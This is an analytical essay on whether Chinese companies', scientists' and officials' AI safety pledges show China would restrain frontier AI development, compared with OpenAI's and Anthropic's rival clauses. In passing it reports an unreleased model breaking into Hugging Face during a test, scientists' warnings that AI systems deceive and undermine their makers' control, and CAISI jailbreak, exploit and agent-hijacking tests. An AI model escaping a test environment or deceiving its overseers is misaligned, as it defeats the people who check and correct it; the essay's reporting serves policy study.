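# Chinese AI safety commitments as evidence on whether China would hold back in an AI race

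## The claim that China will not hold back, and what could test it

Most of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are in the United States and China. The race premise is the claim that China will not restrain its AI development, so US labs that hold back will only lose their lead. In US politics, people use this claim to urge US companies to loosen their safety commitments. Since 2023, leading US companies have published safety frameworks, which set out what risks a company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Chinese companies, scientists and officials have made safety commitments too, many of them since 2024, and their record is the natural place to test the race premise.

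The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, wrote down the version he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety. In paraphrase:

1. The United States has to slow its AI work before someone there builds a system that people cannot control.
2. The United States can slow only if China slows too.
3. China will not slow.
4. So the United States cannot slow either.

The conclusion follows from lines 2 and 3 alone. Line 1 makes it alarming because it concerns loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Anyone who makes this argument already accepts that the danger is real. Thompson adds that many people who defend US strategy on these grounds first tell him they are not experts on China.

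Line 2 also depends on the unstated assumption that being overtaken is worse than the risk of going fast. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that the dilemma between the two countries is real. But he doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over the other, and he says nuclear-security specialists find that idea very hard to accept.

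### How the argument enters a company's rules

A company can make the same argument about itself, saying that it should not adopt a costly safeguard because a careless rival will not. Two leading US labs have written a version of this argument into their safety frameworks.

The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in April 2025 sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model at the High threshold significantly widens existing routes to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, while a model at the Critical threshold opens a route with no precedent. Under "Marginal risk", the framework says that if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment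 does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI had anticipated the objection, since it says it would stay above the rival's level to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." A less conspicuous passage may matter as much. Under it, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI has no duty to announce anything.

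The clause has remained in place through much upheaval. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It did so because a forthcoming model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Both problems arose inside OpenAI and did not involve a Chinese competitor. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as Critical under the existing framework and linked to the company's April 2025 announcement, which contains the clause on rivals.

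Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the older policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, it explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the most careless would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.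 It does promise to follow them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic (2026) has also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

The two policies place the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has gone without them. Anthropic adopts the stricter industry-wide standard only if it can be confident that its rivals have adopted it too, so it would not adopt the standard if it simply didn't know what Chinese labs were doing. Both rules apply to rivals in any country, so a careless US company could have the same effect as a Chinese one.

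### Three claims that travel together

The case for loosening safeguards combines the claims that Chinese labs are close behind, that Chinese actors will not restrain themselves, and that US restraint therefore does harm. Any of these could be true while another is false.

Informed people disagree about how close the Chinese labs are. That question has to be settled by measurement, and signed pledges have no bearing on it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, as putting the US lead at only six to nine months. In the same article, Pukar Hamal, a security executive, argues that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier.

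A pledge also doesn't show how much a month's delay would hurt a US company. The best-known estimate of the cost of safety is by the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Alexander starts from an estimate that the United States has ten times China's computing power, worth one to two years of progress. He then estimates the cost of complying with the safety laws under discussion, such as California's SB 53. These mostly require companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm, such as building weapons or mounting cyberattacks. Alexander estimates that the testing would cost about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI labs told him that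 staff time and delay would bring the figure nearer 1%. He allows another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. Together, these costs would reduce the US lead in computing power from tenfold to about 9.8-fold.

But safety can cost far more than 2%. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, Constantin reported, and OpenAI now requires it for its most capable training runs. Applying that 20% to all training overstates the cost, but even then Alexander's calculation would leave a lead of about 8.3-fold. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. Such delays directly shorten a lead measured in time. If the lead is six months, which is Sacks's lower figure, a two-week pause would use up a thirteenth of it, and a handful of such pauses would use up a substantial share.

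Alexander anticipated part of this by considering whether his estimate is ten times too low. He answers that chip exports would still matter far more. In the projections he cites for 2026, the United States adds 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggles chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continues, and only about twice as much if Washington lets US firms sell China advanced chips. He grants that much stricter rules could seriously slow the United States later, perhaps in the 2030s, once China has solved its chip shortage. He also thinks some safety rules help the United States, since a data centre secured against a runaway AI is also harder for Chinese spies to enter.

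On these numbers, testing and disclosure do not threaten the US lead, and even a fifth more computing leaves most of it intact. A long halt by US companies alone could threaten it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, takes roughly this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He holds that authoritarian states must not build AI first and rejects a general pause partly for that reason. But he wants frontier development to slow down, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Someone can therefore fear a Chinese lead without accepting line 4 of the argument.

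The remaining claim is that Chinese actors will not restrain themselves. Chinese safety commitments bear on this claim and on almost none of the others.

### What restraint would mean, and the same argument in Chinese

"China will not restrain itself" can mean several things. Thompson's line 3 is about slowing down. OpenAI's clause requires much less of a rival, only that it release dangerous models with comparable safeguards. If a Chinese lab tested its models thoroughly but never slowed down, that would support line 3 but give OpenAI no reason to lower its safeguards.

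The Chinese government might also sincerely want to hold back a dangerous model but discover the danger too late. Many Chinese labs publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall after release. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded in July 2026, asked whether Beijing has any mechanism for catching a dangerous model before its weights are published.

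China's willingness to hold back can also change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe Chinese AI policy since 2017 as alternating between control and growth, depending on how the leadership views the country's technical and economic position. If they are right, how strictly China regulates AI when its leaders are confident is a poor guide to what it will do when they are anxious, and vice versa. A Chinese lab could also spend little on safety without being reckless, if it expects to use other companies' work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on US companies' work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their makers intend.

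Some people inside the Chinese labs share the reasoning behind the race premise. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that went viral. Zhang (2026) translates long passages of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run AI models fast, and expects AI to match his work within six months to a year. He considers slacking off, or even sabotaging the training of models, but concludes that this would be pointless because other companies' models would still advance and end his career. So he sees no choice but to join what he calls the "cruel arms race".

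The rivals in that passage are companies in general, and Liu stands to lose his profession. Later in the post, he turns to the United States and says he does not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share advanced AI widely. He likens Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent and also notes that prominent Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to take it down.

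Liu presents his own lack of restraint as a response to everyone else's. His blog shows that people on both sides can be driven by the expectation that nobody else will stop. Evidence of US restraint could therefore, in principle, weaken his reason for racing, while a US lab that loosens its safeguards because of China would strengthen it. However, one engineer's blog is not evidence of company policy, let alone state policy.

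### Why a promise counts for less than a costly act

When a Chinese firm pledges to test its models and hold back dangerous ones, that should persuade a sceptic only to the extent that sincere firms are more likely to sign such pledges than insincere ones. If signing requires no sacrifice and brings good publicity, nearly every firm will sign, so a signature is only weak evidence of sincerity.

In an example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 firms are sincere, meaning they would hold back a dangerous model, and 700 are not. If 95% of the sincere firms and 80% of the insincere ones sign the pledge, 285 sincere and 560 insincere firms sign. For an observer who knows nothing else about a firm, learning that it signed raises the estimated chance that it is sincere from 30% to about 34% (285 of 845).

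Now suppose that sincere firms delay a lucrative release on safety grounds 50% of the time, while insincere ones do so only 5% of the time because delay costs money. Then 150 sincere firms and 35 insincere ones delay, and the observer's confidence that a firm that delays is sincere rises to 81%. The table adds two cases with the same invented starting point.

| What the firm does | Share of sincere firms that do it | Share of insincere firms that do it | Belief that the firm is sincere, from 30% |
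|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Refuses to sign | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Delays a release | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| Delays a release, where insincere firms often delay for other reasons | 50% | 25% | 46% |

When a pledge is easy to sign, refusing it is more informative than signing it. A second pledge of the same kind adds even less information than the first, since a firm that signed one insincerely will probably sign the next. A pledge is stronger evidence when its terms are specific enough for outsiders to check, because breaking it then has consequences for the firm.

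The last row matters most in real cases, where the motive for a costly act is seldom clear. Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Chinese AI* cites China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after Washington had cleared their sale, and raises the question of whether a country in an all-out race would turn chips away. The refusal was costly, but Astral Codex Ten describes self-sufficiency in chips as a deep and long-standing aim of China's, so a government that meant to race with its own hardware might also have refused them.

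### The Chinese bodies, and the word *anquan*

A handful of organisations recur in the Chinese record:

- The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is the industry body through which 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the government-backed research academy that leads the AIIA.
- TC260 is the standards committee, under China's internet regulator, that writes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework.
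- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutes that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute.
- The World AI Conference (WAIC) takes place in Shanghai each July, and the government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan there in 2025.
- Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, is the Beijing developer of the GLM models and one of the 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024.
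- Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organisation, headed by Brian Tse, that reports on AI safety in China and tests models.
- The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and foreign scientists, who issue joint statements, some of them on red lines: behaviours or capabilities that an AI system must never have.

Many Chinese documents on AI are about *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. A text on AI *anquan* may cover loss of control, AI that helps people build weapons, leaked data, foreign espionage or content that the Communist Party wants kept offline. English translators have to choose one word, so readers can't tell from "safety" in a translated title which of these risks the text covers. A company can meet a strict *anquan* rule on political content without ever testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

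## What Chinese companies, scientists and the government promised

### The Seoul Commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Seoul Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The full text is in the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies' most visible commitment was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France was to host in February 2025.

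The framework must set thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable unless it reduced that risk. Each company has to explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and define them clearly enough to tell whether a model has crossed them. The company must assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under Clause IV, it may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the risk left after its safeguards would stay below the thresholds. If safeguards cannot achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

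One Chinese company has promised to stop under stated conditions. Thompson's third line, that China will not slow, amounts to a prediction that the company would break its promise.

The promise gives a company a lot of discretion. The company picks the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, which for Zhipu is the Chinese government. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and it may keep details private where publishing them would increase risk or reveal trade secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Nobody inspects its work or penalizes it for a breach.

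The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, a Chinese lab whose best model trails the US leaders by six months has no frontier model, so the commitments would not require it to test anything. A company would probably not argue this in public, because it would be admitting that it was behind. But if Chinese labs are followers, as Chorzempa thinks, this limit matters more for them than for OpenAI.

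Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, spoke of a "crucial responsibility" to ensure safety and of aligning AI with human values in the UK government's press release on the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Zhang did not mention thresholds or stopping.

Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025 together with Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Three of the 20 companies were then Chinese. The safety frameworks were due at the French summit, which began three days later.

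### The December 2024 Commitments

By then China had its own pledge, the December 2024 Commitments (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, 2024) from the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, a ByteDance subsidiary and two state telecoms groups. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, so all three have made both sets of promises. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was not on the list.

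Under Commitment I, each company promises to name a leader responsible for safety, set up a team to assess risks, and set out how it will identify and deal with them throughout development and deployment. The Seoul signatories made a similar promise to assign roles and resources. The Chinese companies promised more on one point, which was to take "appropriate" safety measures when they open-source a model. The Seoul text has provisions on protecting unreleased weights but none on publishing them.

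Under commitment II, companies promise to red-team their models before every release or update, which means having specialists attack a model to find out how it fails. This applies to all models, including those behind the frontier. The clause is much weaker on what the specialists should look for. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company that checked whether its model gave reliable medical advice would be doing what it promised. The Chinese text does not mention weapons or include the phrase "severe and novel threats", which the Seoul signatories undertook to red-team for.

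Commitments III and IV, on data and infrastructure, are more detailed than anything in the Seoul text. Companies promise to encrypt operational data, control who can access it, and watch for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data. They also promise to run regular break-in tests on their own systems and keep an emergency plan. These measures protect an AI system and its users from attackers but do little for people the system itself might harm.

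Under Commitment V, on transparency, companies promise to disclose how they manage safety and what their models can and cannot do, and to tell the public about potential risks, for example in a service agreement. The Seoul signatories accepted similar duties, and also agreed to report on how they were carrying out the commitments and to explain what part outsiders play in checking them. Commitment VI, on research, covers "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, the closest the Chinese text comes to loss of control. The companies promise to study the problem and share what they find.

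In commitment I of the Chinese pledge, companies promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines", and whether the pledge contains thresholds depends on that phrase. The Chinese term is *anquan fengxian jixian* (安全风险基线), and the baselines are to fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求). This wording comes from CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a reissue of the pledge that left the first five commitments unchanged, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

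A company could treat such a baseline as a limit, but the clause does not link it to severe harm or set any consequence for a model that falls short. The usual Chinese words for a threshold (阈值) and a red line (红线) do not appear, and neither language version contains a promise to pause, withhold or stop anything. At most, the signatories promised to set their own thresholds, with no duty to act if a model crosses them.

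The Chinese commitments have weaker enforcement than the Seoul ones, which at least gave companies a deadline. The Chinese signatories call the commitments their code of conduct and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but they did not set a deadline or name an inspector or a penalty.

### How far the two pledges converge

Singer (2025) compared the two pledges for the Carnegie Endowment in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a month after the Chinese one appeared, and saw "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. The wording is sometimes identical, and Singer concludes that the Chinese drafters probably worked from the Seoul text. He thinks this fits a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance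 Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first summit in the series.

This reading holds for the clauses on safety teams, testing before release and disclosure, but not for the purpose of the testing. Singer writes that both groups promised to red-team for severe threats, but only the Seoul signatories did. He acknowledges a larger difference himself, which is that the Seoul text is fundamentally about red lines and what companies do when they reach them, while the Chinese text is not. He suggests this is because Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI and would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The difference considerably weakens the claim in the article's title, because a promise about stopping is the part of a safety pledge that bears most directly on whether China would hold back in a race.

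The signatures support the same conclusion. Singer reports that the organisers of the Seoul Commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. He doubts that the others lacked interest. If they lacked political cover, the December pledge provided it, yet two months later only MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the Seoul Commitments. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei had not. Their absence is stronger evidence than their signatures would have been, though they may have had reasons unrelated to safety, such as not wanting to be held accountable through a list that foreign governments keep.

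Singer's argument about the state's role is stronger. CAICT belongs to China's industry ministry, which also guides the AIIA, so the December 2024 Commitments had a kind of official backing that US companies' promises lack. AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and a joint industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which Singer writes became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the Commitments also became a basis for regulation, their vague clauses could become more binding than anything signed in Seoul.

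The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, objects that the two sides use the same words to mean different things. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to national standards issued in March 2025. Red-teaming under those standards involves a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. When the China Media Project asked Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, neither named any, and both praised the government's work for ethnic cultures.

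A company can therefore red-team diligently, in the official Chinese sense, without ever asking its model about pathogens. Companies may still test for other risks, and the China Media Project acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international ones.

### What the scientists asked for

Chinese scientists have put their names to far stricter language than Chinese companies have. At IDAIS-Beijing, on 10 and 11 March 2024, the participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five red lines:

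- No AI system should be able to copy itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and take part.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
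- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to require registration of models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and to be able to halt the spread of dangerous models. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that a model will not cross a red line, through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof. The signatories also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

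IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. It also lists Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. No government signed, and a researcher who signs cannot commit an employer. But Zhang runs a company, and could have acted on the demand for a third of the budget without waiting for anyone else.

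IDAIS-Shanghai, held from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. Its participants wrote that some systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' safety and control efforts. According to IDAIS's summary of the statement, the signatories want rules that require developers to evaluate and red-team advanced models before release and to monitor them before and after release. They want the international community to agree on verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also want research into systems that are designed to be safe from the start.

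The industry signatories in Shanghai were less prominent than those in Beijing. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, signed, but nobody from Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek did. Two CAICT officials who hold posts in the AIIA also signed. Wei Kai chairs its general working group, and Hu Naying chairs a governance group on AI security. So people who help run the body behind the December 2024 Commitments endorsed red lines that those commitments lack. This makes it less likely that the Chinese side left out red lines because it had never thought about them.

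After both meetings, the scientists took their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. According to IDAIS, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. That is evidence that the ideas reached people with power, but officials can express enthusiasm in a private meeting without committing to anything. A fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, turned to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Yao and the other signatories called on states to commit to preventing both together.

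### The Action Plan

The day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, the organisers of WAIC released the Action Plan. Its 13 proposals for international cooperation cover innovation, infrastructure and sustainability as well as safety, according to Concordia AI's summary. The safety provisions are quite specific in places. Countries would assess risks, prepare emergency responses, share information about threats, and build testing platforms whose results they all recognise. They would also spend more on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and make misuse traceable. Open-source communities would get safety guidelines and a compliance system. Much of this would run through the United Nations and international standards bodies.

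Shared testing would matter most for the race premise. Test results that both countries accepted would be one way to give Anthropic the confidence in its rivals that its policy calls for.

However, the plan is a set of proposals to other countries, has no legal force and imposes no duty on any Chinese developer. It came out under the conference's name, not directly from the central government, and Concordia AI found no public sign of an agency responsible for carrying it out. None of the safety provisions that Concordia AI lists includes a threshold or a requirement to stop.

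The events around the release gave more attention to development and the spread of AI into wide use, especially in poorer countries. Premier Li Qiang said at the opening that people should always control AI, and he also stressed help for the Global South and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and unequal access to AI as major challenges. Concordia AI notes that risk prevention was on the agenda but received little emphasis in the official summary. In the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), the hosts again called for preventing malicious use and keeping AI under human control, still phrasing these as things "we should" do.

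### One dangerous model under each text

Suppose a Chinese company tests a new model before release and finds that it gives novices real help in making a biological weapon.

The Seoul Commitments apply if the company is Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI and the model counts as frontier AI. The company should already have a threshold for this risk. If the model crosses it, the company must add safeguards until the remaining risk falls below the threshold, or give up the model. Publishing the weights would make this harder, because only safeguards that users could not remove would count. The outcome still depends on the company's own judgment. A company that had never set a threshold would have broken its earlier promise to do so, but would not have triggered the duty to stop.

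The other December signatories promised much less. DeepSeek, for example, would have to follow its own risk procedure, tell the public about potential dangers and, if it released the weights, take whatever safety measures it considered appropriate. It could then publish the model. It might never have found the problem, since no clause requires it to test for biological weapons risks. Ignorance of the danger could not explain this omission after July 2025, when Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at WAIC that people could misuse advanced AI in the biological, chemical and nuclear fields. The pledge reissued that month includes a promise to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", without naming any.

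IDAIS-Beijing implies that such a model should not exist if the help it gives is substantial, but the signatories have no power to block it. The table compares the five texts.

| Text | Who stands behind it in China | What the company must do | Could it still release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitments (May 2024) | Zhipu; MiniMax and 01.AI from February 2025 | Bring the risk below its own threshold, or not develop or deploy the model | Only if it judges the remaining risk tolerable |
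| December 2024 Commitments | 17 companies | Follow its own risk procedure and inform the public of potential risks | Yes |
| IDAIS-Beijing (March 2024) | Scientists and some executives, as individuals | Nothing; the signatories want governments to prevent such models | Yes |
| IDAIS-Shanghai (July 2025) | Scientists, a start-up founder and two CAICT officials, as individuals | Nothing; the signatories want mandatory testing and monitoring | Yes |
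| Action Plan (July 2025) | The organisers of WAIC, with government support | Nothing; the plan contains proposals for states to assess risks and share warnings | Yes |

DeepSeek or Alibaba could therefore release such a model with weak safeguards and still argue that they had kept every promise they made in December 2024. Zhipu could not make the same argument if it had set an honest threshold. OpenAI's clause on rivals covers releases of this kind.

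## What companies and researchers did after the promises

The Seoul Commitments are the easiest of these promises to check because they had a deadline. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were to publish safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit in France. Eight months later, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

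As of 3 June 2026, Zhipu still had not published a framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. The index does not grade MiniMax or 01.AI, so the latest evidence on those two is Elmgren and colleagues' assessment. All five US companies in the index have a framework, but the institute is still urging the French developer Mistral, which also signed in Seoul, to publish a full one.

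Zhipu's promise to stop therefore depends on thresholds it has not shown to anyone outside the company. A Chinese template for such thresholds has existed since July 2025, when the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework written with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines, and early-warning indicators below them, for seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception of the people in charge, self-replication, and collusion between systems. The lab then tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models for signs that they had crossed the red lines or the early-warning indicators.

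Elmgren and colleagues call this a significant step, though they rate Chinese work of this kind as far less mature than similar US and British work. The lab ran its tests with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The framework is a voluntary guideline for developers. But Chinese researchers had now written the thresholds that the December 2024 Commitments lacked, and Zhipu could have adopted them almost a year before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

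### Whether DeepSeek dropped out

Elmgren and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" when Chinese institutions restated the December pledge in July 2025. Its absence would matter if it were a refusal, but a reader replied under the article that the restatement was a work plan that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported how they were keeping the original pledge.

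The member institutes of CnAISDA launched the restated text, with CAICT in charge. It lists no companies and none signed it, so the lack of a DeepSeek signature doesn't show that DeepSeek refused to sign. The original 17 companies remained on the pledge's website, where Concordia AI found five new names: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. The restated text sets out seven commitments in full, and the plan to carry them out is in CAICT's announcement.

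The evidence for the claim about reporting is weaker. According to CAICT's 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, 18 of the 22 signatories disclosed what they had done. They gave 43 examples, on topics such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. CAICT does not name the 18. Concordia AI found the disclosures "relatively generic", with little detail about any one company. No one had verified them by January 2026, when CAICT was still proposing tests as a future way to check companies' disclosures.

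So DeepSeek's supposed withdrawal should not count against it, and the 43 examples should not count for much in anyone's favour.

CAICT's examples elsewhere in the report are more informative. It uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* to show how a company can set limits on frontier risks. For tests that catch a model deceiving its testers, it cites Anthropic, OpenAI and two specialist groups, Apollo Research and LASR Labs. Its Chinese example of a company with red lines is Alibaba, whose red lines cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. The AIIA's own safety benchmark has more than a million test items, but it initially covered prohibited content, data security and social ethics, and added a category for frontier risks only in a 2025 revision. CAICT runs the Chinese pledge, so it had good reason to feature a Chinese company with a threshold for severe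 risks if it knew of one, though it may simply have picked famous cases.

### How many test results companies publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to measure disclosure across the whole industry in *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, a report of October 2026. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results, drawing on Reuters:

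| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published result that matches a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the model.

The 3.6% is not a compliance rate, mainly because commitment II of the Chinese pledge requires companies to red-team models but not to publish the results. A company that tested everything and published nothing would have kept commitment II and still scored zero in SemiAnalysis's count. Some private testing certainly happened, because Chinese rules require a safety assessment before a public chatbot goes online. The count also begins more than three years before either pledge existed. It averages 95 releases per company, which must include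 many small models and variants of the same model. A developer that tests a large model and then publishes six smaller versions may see no reason to issue seven reports. Moonshot, one of the nine companies, was neither an original signatory nor one of the five that joined later.

The rate would still be low after correcting for the dates. If only a third of the 857 models came out after December 2024, and all 31 published results belong to that third, the rate would be about 11%. Silence about 813 releases is also harder to reconcile with Commitment V, on transparency, which covers how a company manages safety and what its models can and cannot do.

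The count best supports the narrower conclusion that, for nearly all Chinese models, outsiders have no test results on the day of release. Anthropic's policy calls for confidence in rivals, and a Chinese lab that tests in private gives the company no grounds for that confidence, however good the tests are.

### What outside testers found in GLM-5.2

Outsiders can fill part of the gap by testing the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, tested GLM-5.2, whose weights Zhipu published on 16 June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyberattack skills it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February.

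The gap varied a lot by task. GLM-5.2 matched the leading US models in competition mathematics. On a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2's rewritten programs passed 42% of the checks, compared with 61% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Zhipu had advertised its model as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. That claim matters because the Seoul Commitments cover only models that match the most advanced ones. Zhipu could cite CAISI's results to argue that GLM-5.2 was exempt, but its own advertising makes that argument awkward.

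CAISI also tested whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether outsiders can make it act against its user. Some tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | Made 30 requests with an openly harmful purpose, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
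| Building an exploit | Set 10 tasks of turning a known browser flaw into a working attack | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology | Asked questions from a private set | Answered more often than US models, less often than other Chinese models |
| Agent hijacking | Hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents | No attack succeeded |

Together, the first two rows show that GLM-5.2 refuses a user who announces a criminal purpose but helps one who presents the same work as a technical exercise. Security researchers build exploits for legitimate reasons, so a developer might allow this deliberately. Without a published threshold, nobody outside Zhipu can tell whether the company weighed the risk and accepted it or never assessed it. Zhipu reported no results of its own for cyber skills, hijacking or safeguards.

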